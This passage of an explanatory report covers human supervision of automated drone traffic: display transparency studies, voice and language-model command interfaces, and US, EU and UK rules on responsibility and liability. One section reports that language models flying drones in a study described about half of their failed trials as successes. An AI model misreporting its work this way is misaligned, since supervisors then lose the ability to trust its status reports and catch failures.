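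In their example, a medical drone is flying from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft while an airliner is about to land across its path. The figures in this table are invented and are based on a minimum distance of 1,000 metres between the drone and the airliner.

| Question | What the display could show | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| What will the drone do? | Turn left in 20 seconds, then rejoin its route | Operational |
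| What is the goal? | The fastest route without a conflict | Operational |
| What difference will it make? | Old route: 400 metres from the airliner. New route: 1,050 metres, arriving 40 seconds late | Operational |
| What limits the choice? | Battery range, wind and closed areas | Domain |
| Which other routes did the software try? | A wider turn, 1,800 metres from the airliner | Engineering |
| How did it compare them? | By delay: 40 seconds against 55 | Engineering |
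| How did it search? | An animation of the routes in the order it tried them | Engineering |

The operational information shows the supervisor that the new route keeps the minimum distance with only 50 metres to spare. The engineering information shows that a wider turn would add another 750 metres of margin and 15 more seconds of delay. The routing program in Zou and Borst's study would still choose the first route, because it selects the fastest safe route regardless of extra margin. A supervisor might reasonably prefer the wider turn on a gusty day.

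### What 24 people wanted to see

Zou and Borst's *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* (2023) reports a survey of 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone operators and engineers. Participants read descriptions of 20 pieces of information and rated how useful each would be in three situations near Rotterdam's airport: one rerouted drone, one drone for which the software could not find a route, and several drones at once.

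Both groups rated operational information significantly higher than engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful". But the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. In the medical drone example, the main disadvantage of the chosen route only becomes clear when the route is compared with the wider turn, which counts as engineering information.

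Participants found wind speed and direction less useful than the other limits. Zou and Borst suggest showing how the wind affects the drones instead, for example by marking areas where it is too strong for them to fly. Such markings might have helped the Wing pilots who missed the stronger winds in their weather report.

The survey found no significant difference between the needs of controllers and drone experts, and Zou and Borst suggest that one design could suit both. The evidence for this is weak, because a survey with 12 people in each group has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Some comments suggest that their needs may differ, since drone experts liked seeing the probability of a conflict, while one controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability".

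The 2025 paper extends the same survey. The two papers have the same number of participants and several identical test results, so they are not independent evidence. The 2025 paper adds a second round, in which participants rated 14 pictures of how the information might look on a screen. After seeing the pictures, controllers thought the information was less useful than they had expected with one drone, but more useful with several. Drone experts thought it was less useful than they had expected in both situations.

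### When the software cannot find a route

Participants showed the most interest in engineering information when the automation failed, but the statistical support for this is limited. Controllers rated this information significantly higher in the failure situation than in the situation with several drones, but Zou and Borst report no significant difference between the failure situation and the simple situation with one drone. Drone experts' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between the situations, and the picture round did not include the failure situation.

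People would understandably want to look further inside the software when it finds no route. Zou and Borst describe how a supervisor could look for the cause in steps. The supervisor would first check what would happen on the old route, which might reveal that a new airliner has appeared, and then check the limits, in case the battery is low or the headwind too strong. If neither explains the failure, the supervisor would look at the search itself. The program divides the airspace into a grid, and squares that are too large can hide a gap that the drone could fit through.

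This would help find a fault, but it could easily take longer than the 50 seconds available in the earlier helicopter example, so the drone needs a safe response that does not depend on the diagnosis. One participant wrote that if the software finds no route, the drone "should never cross a route with manned traffic". The drone could hold or land first, and the supervisor could find out why afterwards.

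None of the 24 participants in the study supervised any traffic, simulated or real, or used the new displays to make a decision. Their answers show what they expected to find useful, and people can want information that slows them down or reject information that would help. Zou and Borst do cite earlier research in which transparency improved performance with several uncrewed vehicles.

They also review three European projects on software that suggests solutions to controllers of crewed aircraft. In ARTIMATION, controllers preferred the display that showed only the solution because they were short of time, and thought explanations would be more useful in training. The results of TAPAS suggested that controllers may trust the software if it tells them enough to keep track of the situation. In MAHALO, controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of working than when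 the software explained it. But acceptance is a poor measure of safety, because a controller may also accept a bad suggestion that looks familiar.

### Too much on the screen

If a display showed all 20 pieces of information for each of 20 drones, the supervisor would have 400 things to look at, which would take more than three minutes at half a second each. Extra layers can also hide the aircraft. Participants in the survey worried about this and wanted less engineering information when there were several drones, although conflicts are more likely in busy traffic.

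One solution is to hide most of the information until someone asks for it. The controllers generally preferred to click on an aircraft or hover over it, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts more often wanted to switch on a layer of information for all the drones or let the software decide when to show it. More than a quarter of the controllers would never show the algorithm's inner workings. Hiding them would keep the screen clear but rule out the last of Zou and Borst's steps for finding the cause of a failure.

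Another solution is to show a warning on the part of the route where the problem will occur. Feldman, Martin and colleagues, in *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, asked 16 people to check the routes of several simulated drones before take-off. On one of the two displays, the route line changed colour where the battery would run low. Participants liked this because they could see which part of the flight had the problem, but they also wanted that display to show all the flights in a single view. The displays scored 72.3 and 74.6 out of 100 for ease of use, both above the level the researchers considered good.

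### Drones over a model city

Height is also hard to see on a flat map. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the drones in a three-dimensional model of a city. The supervisor sees the model through a mixed-reality headset, like a miniature on a table, and can turn it, zoom in on one drone, or draw a new route between the buildings. A flat map and a list of alerts float beside the model.

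Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the inspection's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
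| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots understood the overall job fairly well but lost track of individual drones. With five drones, they had time to improve the routes. With 15, several pilots mostly left the drones to the software and reacted to alerts. They also reported a higher workload as the fleet grew, unlike the Wing pilots. One likely reason is that satellite navigation failures became more frequent with larger fleets, and pilots often had to fly the affected drones by hand.

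The fall in output per drone is harder to interpret, because fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points and some may have had few points left to inspect.

Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 10 drones a realistic range for close inspection of buildings, where drones need much more individual help than on a delivery route. The study did not compare the model city with an ordinary screen, so we cannot tell from it whether the model city improved awareness.

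The pilots' comments are more useful for design. One turned off the layer of scanned points because it cluttered the view, and another confused it with the planned inspection points. In an early version, the model automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost sight of the rest of the fleet, so the researchers made the zoom gentler. Pilots also suggested grouping drones by building. A traffic manager could similarly watch one delivery service as a group and expand the group to see individual drones only when something goes wrong.

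### Asking for a detour in words

A manager could also tell the system what to do in ordinary language. *Agent 3, change your route* (Kim and Kim, 2023) describes a manager at an air taxi landing site who notices congestion on one corridor and asks for a detour. The system has to find the affected aircraft, work out which ones it can reach directly, and send them the new route. In the example, six aircraft are affected and two of them, including aircraft 3, are out of range, so a neighbouring traffic system has to pass the message on. The manager then gets confirmation that the plans have changed.

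Kim and Kim used fixed logical rules, which let people trace why each aircraft received its instructions. They hoped to add a language model later and had not tested the idea with users.

In November 2026, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues tested spoken commands for small groups of drones (*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*). One program turned the speech into text, and a small language model picked out the action and the drone. The researchers used artificial voices with 11 accents.

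| Result | Clear audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Action and drone both right | 70.5% | 62.9% |
| "Catastrophic failure" rate | 7.4% | 15.3% |

A catastrophic failure here means wrongly carrying out a critical command, such as landing. The test was deliberately hard. Some commands left out the drone's name, and the researchers changed some harmless commands into critical ones. Even so, these error rates are far too high for directing traffic over a city. The system's rules require a person to confirm critical commands, but no people took part in the test, so it did not measure how many errors a person would catch.

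Some of the mistakes came from words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". Others would happen even if the supervisor typed the commands. The system had trouble telling "suspend", which makes a drone hover, from "abort", which ends its mission and makes it return or land. A supervisor who said "halt" as a helicopter approached could get either one. An average accuracy score counts this the same as any other mistake. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds the same weakness in the usual tests of air traffic control language.

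Larger language models do better with written requests. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested models flying single drones, mostly in simulation. Of 1,037 trials, 123 failed (11.9%). The rest include safety tests that a model could pass by refusing a dangerous request. Only three of nine trials succeeded on a longer survey flight that the model had to supervise.

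More worrying for a supervisor, the models reported 62 of the 123 failures as successes. In 30 of these cases, the model repeated a false message from the researchers' control software. In the most common type of failure, the model sent the next command before the drone had arrived. One model's final message read "MISSION COMPLETE" but gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point, when the drone should have been at the launch point.

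Long conversations can cause similar problems. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. The models sounded like controllers but often got the content wrong, and their mistakes built up. In one case, a model kept answering "Roger" and failed to hand the pilot over to the next airport. It gave the right instruction when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's.

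Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but none of these tests measured how well a traffic manager would work with one. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) comes closer to a traffic manager's job by turning one written instruction into a mission for up to five drones and predicting how long it will take. All 255 of its missions were simulated, with no human participants.

Ramos Silva and Burke's results suggest keeping both the safety limits and the status reports outside the language model. No drone left its permitted area in 110 trials that tested the geofence. The model refused the request in 48 trials, and a separate program blocked the flight in the other 62. For Kim and Kim's detour, the screen could highlight the six aircraft and their new routes before the manager approves the request. It could then tick off each aircraft only when that aircraft's data confirmed the change. If aircraft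 3 never received the message, the manager would see five ticks instead of six, even if the language model reported that the detour was complete.

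## Who is responsible: the roles that regulators assign

A conventional flight has a pilot in command, who is responsible for its safety and may lose their licence for neglecting it. In a drone fleet, the person with that title may monitor 76 aircraft without being able to steer any of them. The United States has proposed making the drone company responsible instead. The European Union divides the duties among the company, the remote pilot and the service supplier, and the United Kingdom has kept EU-era duties for companies and remote pilots.

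Neither the American proposal nor the EU's drone traffic regulation creates a job like Sam's, in which one person oversees every company's drones over a city.

### The American proposal

The FAA published its proposed rule for routine BVLOS flights, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would replace today's waivers and exemptions with standard requirements. An executive order had called for a final rule by April 2026. Instead, the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress, according to Ryan.

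The final rule may change any of the proposed duties. The FAA asked for more comments in January 2026, but only about right of way and how aircraft make their positions known electronically, not about the staffing rules.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of a company's flights, including whether its staff had the right training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The fleet supervisor's job corresponds to the flight coordinator's, not to that of the similarly titled operations supervisor, who is more like a head of operations.

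The drone's manufacturer would also strongly influence the human role. According to DroneXL's guide to the proposal (2025), a flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If they did not, and the FAA accepted this, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. The instructions would also state how many drones one coordinator may supervise, although the FAA says it would evaluate each proposal to fly several drones individually.

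Wing, Zipline and Amazon design their own drones, so each could write the instructions that determine how many coordinators it has to employ. This makes the FAA's review of those instructions especially important.

A coordinator would need five hours of experience with the drone model in the previous 12 months. Shifts could last up to 14 hours, with a weekly limit of 50 hours. Shifts that long may be reasonable for someone busy with varied tasks, but according to the research Bainbridge cited, people can watch effectively for only half an hour when almost nothing changes.

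### Permits, certificates and fleet limits

Companies would need either a permit, for lower-risk flights, or a certificate. The permit limits depend on the type of work (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework*, 2025).

| Work under a permit | Active drones | Maximum weight | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
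| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Public safety and conservation, under government contract | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |

Category 1 covers remote areas and category 5 covers the centres of major cities. The limit of 100 delivery drones applies to the company, not to each coordinator, so a company would be within the limit whether it had one coordinator for 100 drones or four coordinators for 25 each.

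A delivery company would need a certificate to run a larger fleet or fly over denser neighbourhoods. It would then have to run a formal training programme, assess the risk to people on the ground, and set up a safety management system, a continuous process for finding and reducing hazards. Most of the large-scale city traffic that Zipline and Uber are planning would probably require a certificate.

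Both routes require the company to name its operations supervisor when it applies, according to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). The company would also have to keep a record of who was assigned to each flight, so investigators could identify those people after an accident.

### Limits on manual control

Part 108 would rule out joysticks, pedals and throttles. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as a new heading, height or speed.

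DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises comments from many operators, who objected that the restriction would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

The objection is weak for parcel delivery, because a supervisor with 76 drones has no time to fly one by hand, and a command to pause or land is quicker than a joystick. The objection is stronger for close inspection work. In the FleetScape experiment, pilots inspecting buildings often had to fly drones manually after satellite navigation failed. A ban on manual control would be safe for this work only if the drones could handle such failures themselves.

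The proposal also seems unsettled about how closely people must supervise flights. Experts cited in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* found that it sometimes distinguishes between levels of supervision inconsistently, but they also expected flights with little supervision to bring economic benefits.

### Approving the suppliers

The FAA would approve service suppliers, which it calls automated data service providers, in two steps under a separate set of rules, Part 146. A supplier would first need a certificate as an organisation, based on evidence such as its staff training and how it manages quality and changes. It would then need authorisation for each service, such as strategic deconfliction.

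For each authorisation, the supplier would have to prove that the service meets its performance requirements, follows a published industry standard and can exchange data with other services. The exchange must also prevent a sender from later denying that it sent a message. That would help investigators work out whether a supplier had received a rival's flight plan before it approved a conflicting one.

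A drone company could act as its own supplier, as some already do. It could then plan a flight, check it for conflicts and supervise it. This would save a handover but remove an independent check, so the FAA's testing of the software would matter more.

The Transportation Trades Department's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) objects that the proposal does not explain clearly how several suppliers in the same airspace would work with each other or with air traffic control. The department represents 39 unions, including air traffic controllers. Competing suppliers already exchange flight plans every day for deliveries near Dallas, which partly answers the concern about suppliers working together but does much less to answer the one about air traffic control.

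According to the unions' letter, the FAA does not intend to use its air traffic control system to separate Part 108 drones or manage the overall efficiency of their traffic. It would approve each company's area of operations and authorise the suppliers. Software would then coordinate the traffic, and no public official would watch all of it the way Sam does.

### Europe's U-space regulation

The EU's U-space regulation gives suppliers more explicit duties during a flight. In airspace that a country has designated as U-space, four services are mandatory:

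- Network identification shares the identity and position of each drone during its flight.
- Geo-awareness tells drone companies about closed and restricted areas.
- Flight authorisation checks each plan against other flights and restrictions.
- Traffic information tells drone companies about other aircraft near their drones.

Each country decides whether to require two more services, weather information and conformance monitoring. The American proposal would instead require conformance monitoring and strategic deconfliction for several categories of flights.

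In Europe, a drone company that receives traffic information must act to avoid any collision hazard. It therefore cannot leave safety entirely to its supplier once a flight has approval.

Public authorities hold the power to restrict airspace. Countries designate U-space airspace after assessing its risks and set the conditions for flying there. In controlled airspace, air traffic control can temporarily move the boundary between drones and crewed aircraft. Suppliers have to apply these restrictions and pass them on, but they cannot close an area they consider too crowded.

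Sam would therefore need a legal basis for her geofences. She could work for air traffic control, or for a public body that the country had given the task. An employee of a service supplier could recommend a closure over a football stadium, but could not impose it on a competitor's drones.

The EU's 2019 general rules for drone flights add duties for the people who operate the aircraft. For riskier flights, including most BVLOS deliveries, the company must designate a remote pilot for each one. A remote pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and end a flight that may endanger other aircraft or people. If a flight is fully autonomous, so that a remote pilot cannot intervene, the company must have procedures that allocate the pilot's duties to someone or something else.

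### Sam on Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for how people and AI share work. Its 2024 guidance describes three levels, each with two parts. The examples apply them to a traffic manager.

| Level | Role of the software | Example from Sam's job |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Collects or analyses information | Draws a heat map of congestion |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Suggests three places for a geofence |
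| 2A | Carries out a task under a person's direction | Reroutes flights around the geofence she has placed |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Adjusts the geofence with her as traffic changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person ready to respond to an alert | Closes an area and alerts her if a drone fails to leave |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Separates two delivery drones that nobody is watching |

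Most of Sam's work in the Linköping study fits level 2A. She decides where traffic may go, and software works out the consequences for each flight. Routine separation of drones is closer to level 3, because she does not supervise the individual decisions and could not keep up with them.

The match is only approximate, because EASA designed the guidance for machine learning, while software that checks whether two boxes overlap can follow fixed rules. The comparison still shows that one job can include several levels. If a regulator classified all of Sam's job as level 2, it could wrongly assume that she was also supervising the separation of drones.

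### The United Kingdom

The UK did not inherit the U-space regulation, because the EU adopted it in April 2021, after the Brexit transition had ended. The UK kept the 2019 rules for drone flights and has since amended them.

The two main parties under these rules are the operator, usually a company, and the remote pilot. The operator must set safe procedures, choose a competent remote pilot and make sure staff know their duties. The remote pilot must be fit to fly, check the conditions beforehand, follow the authorisation, and stop the flight if continuing would be dangerous.

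This works well when one pilot flies one drone. With a large automated fleet, a supervisor may have a duty to stop a dangerous flight but no realistic way of finding out that it is dangerous. The rules were not written for suppliers whose software decides which flights may take off, so they cover those suppliers' duties to the pilot in much less detail.

### One mistake under three sets of rules

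Suppose a supplier's software uses an out-of-date flight plan and approves two drones from rival companies for the same stretch of air at the same time. The drones fly towards each other, each at 60 miles per hour. The fleet supervisor responsible for one of them has 75 other drones in the air and does not notice.

Conformance monitoring raises no alarm because both drones are following their plans. The supervisor's display may not help either, because a competitor's drone might not appear on displays like the ones the Wing pilots used in the Oregon State experiment.

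| Who | Authority | Information | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service supplier | Refuse or withdraw approval | Both plans, if its data is current | Several minutes, starting before take-off |
| Fleet supervisor | Redirect or land one of the drones | The other drone only if the display includes it | 30 seconds from when the drones are a mile apart |
| Drone company | Choose the supplier, display, alarms and staffing | Earlier faults and complaints from staff | Months |
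| Regulator | Approve or suspend the supplier | Test results and reports of failures | Months or years |

The supplier had the best chance to prevent the conflict. The supervisor had the authority to stop it but probably lacked the information. Thirty seconds would be enough only if an alarm sounded immediately. A tower controller would have a role only near an airport, and might not see either plan. If there were a traffic manager like Sam, she could close the area, but she would have no reason to unless the software alerted her to the conflict.

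Under the American proposal, the drone company would be responsible for safe operation even though another company's software made the mistake. The operations supervisor would have final authority over the company's flights, but might be asleep when this one took off. The flight coordinator would be expected to intervene. The FAA could also take action against the software supplier if its service did not meet the requirements of its authorisation.

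Companies would have to report a failed data service to the FAA. Reporting would help prevent a second conflict, but only if someone noticed the first. If two drones passed 50 feet apart and continued their deliveries, the failure could go unreported unless software later compared their approved plans.

In the EU, the supplier would have broken a specific duty, because it may approve a flight only if the plan does not overlap with another approved flight, subject to the priority rules. The drone company could also be at fault. If the traffic information service had reported the approaching drone, the company had to act on that report, and it would struggle to defend a display that left the warning out.

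Under the British rules, a regulator would look at both the company and the remote pilot. The pilot was required to end a dangerous flight, but the regulator would have to decide whether a reasonable pilot could have known about the danger. The company would have to explain why its procedures relied on someone noticing a drone that might not have been on the screen.

All three systems would also depend on the drones' own avoidance equipment. In the United States, it is not yet clear enough who must ensure that this equipment works. In February 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the FAA set clear federal and nonfederal roles for giving drones the ability to detect, avoid and communicate with other aircraft. The Department of Transportation agreed.

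### Who pays for the damage

Being responsible to a regulator is different from being liable for damage. If the two drones collide and a battery falls on a pedestrian, the regulator can fine or suspend a company, but the pedestrian also needs compensation.

In the United States, the pedestrian would generally sue under state law. The drone company might argue that it had relied on an FAA-approved supplier, and the supplier might reply that the company should have monitored its own drones. A court could find both negligent. A contract between the company and the supplier could decide which of them ultimately pays, but it would not bind the pedestrian, who never signed it.

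The U-space regulation requires suppliers to have arrangements to cover liabilities arising from their work. If one supplier uses another's services, their agreement must specify how they divide liability. These rules make it more likely that there is money to pay a claim. The regulation does not set the share a supplier should pay when its software approved conflicting flights and a supervisor missed the warning, so national courts would have to decide.

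A new EU product liability law may make some claims easier because it treats software as a product, and people injured by a defective product do not have to prove negligence. The law applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court might still have to decide whether a faulty flight approval came from a defective product or a badly performed service.

British law gives the pedestrian a more direct route to compensation. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner generally has to pay for damage on the ground even if no one proves negligence. The Act long predates delivery drones, but its wording appears broad enough to include them. After paying, the owner could try to recover the money from the supplier.

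It may be unclear whose drone the battery came from, and the Act's rule about damage on the ground does not cover the damage the drones did to each other in the air. The two companies would need to argue about that damage under ordinary negligence law or their contracts.

### From the pilot to the company

The FAA argues that companies should be responsible because technology increasingly does what pilots used to do. According to DroneXL's guide, the agency does not think a pilot certificate makes sense for people who mainly check that the automation is working. The company chooses that automation and trains the people who watch it.

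The example of the two drones supports this. The company had months to demand a better display, while the supervisor had at most 30 seconds to act. Punishing the supervisor would change little, because the next supervisor would have the same screen and number of drones. Making the company pay gives it a reason to add an alarm.

The Melbourne light show supports the same conclusion. An individual pilot could have been more careful that night, but only the company could change the launch procedure for every later show.

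The main objection is that companies would also decide what counts as adequate training. Pilot Institute, which sells courses for drone pilots, pointed out that airline dispatchers, who help plan and monitor flights from the ground, need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute wants flight coordinators to hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an added rating for autonomous BVLOS flights. The company would benefit from such a requirement, but its concern is reasonable.

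The unions say five hours of supervised experience is too little, since other commercial operations require at least 25. The comparison is imperfect because a coordinator does not need to learn to fly an airliner. The difficulties that trainees from outside aviation had in NASA's drone traffic tests are more relevant. A standard test of whether coordinators understand messages and their safety implications would be easier to justify than a test of manual flying.

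Some drone companies are uneasy too. DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that weakens accountability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the proposal uses "operator" inconsistently, so a large business that flies drones as a sideline may not know which of its departments and employees the rules cover.

Making the company responsible also assumes that it is big enough to handle the work. Amazon can employ people to run a safety management system, but industry organisations told the FAA that such requirements would place a disproportionate burden on smaller firms and public safety agencies, according to DLA Piper. In a business with three employees, moving responsibility from the pilot to the company may only add paperwork for the same person.

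Removing the certificate could also make it harder for a coordinator to refuse an order. A licensed pilot who stops flying in strong wind can tell a manager that continuing would put the licence at risk. A flight coordinator without a licence could not make that argument, and might worry more about losing the job. Management and time pressure, as in Melbourne, could also affect deliveries on a busy evening.

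The company's operations manual could address part of this problem by letting every coordinator pause departures without asking a manager and requiring a second person to agree before departures resume. The FAA would receive the manual with the company's application and could check for these rules before approving the fleet.
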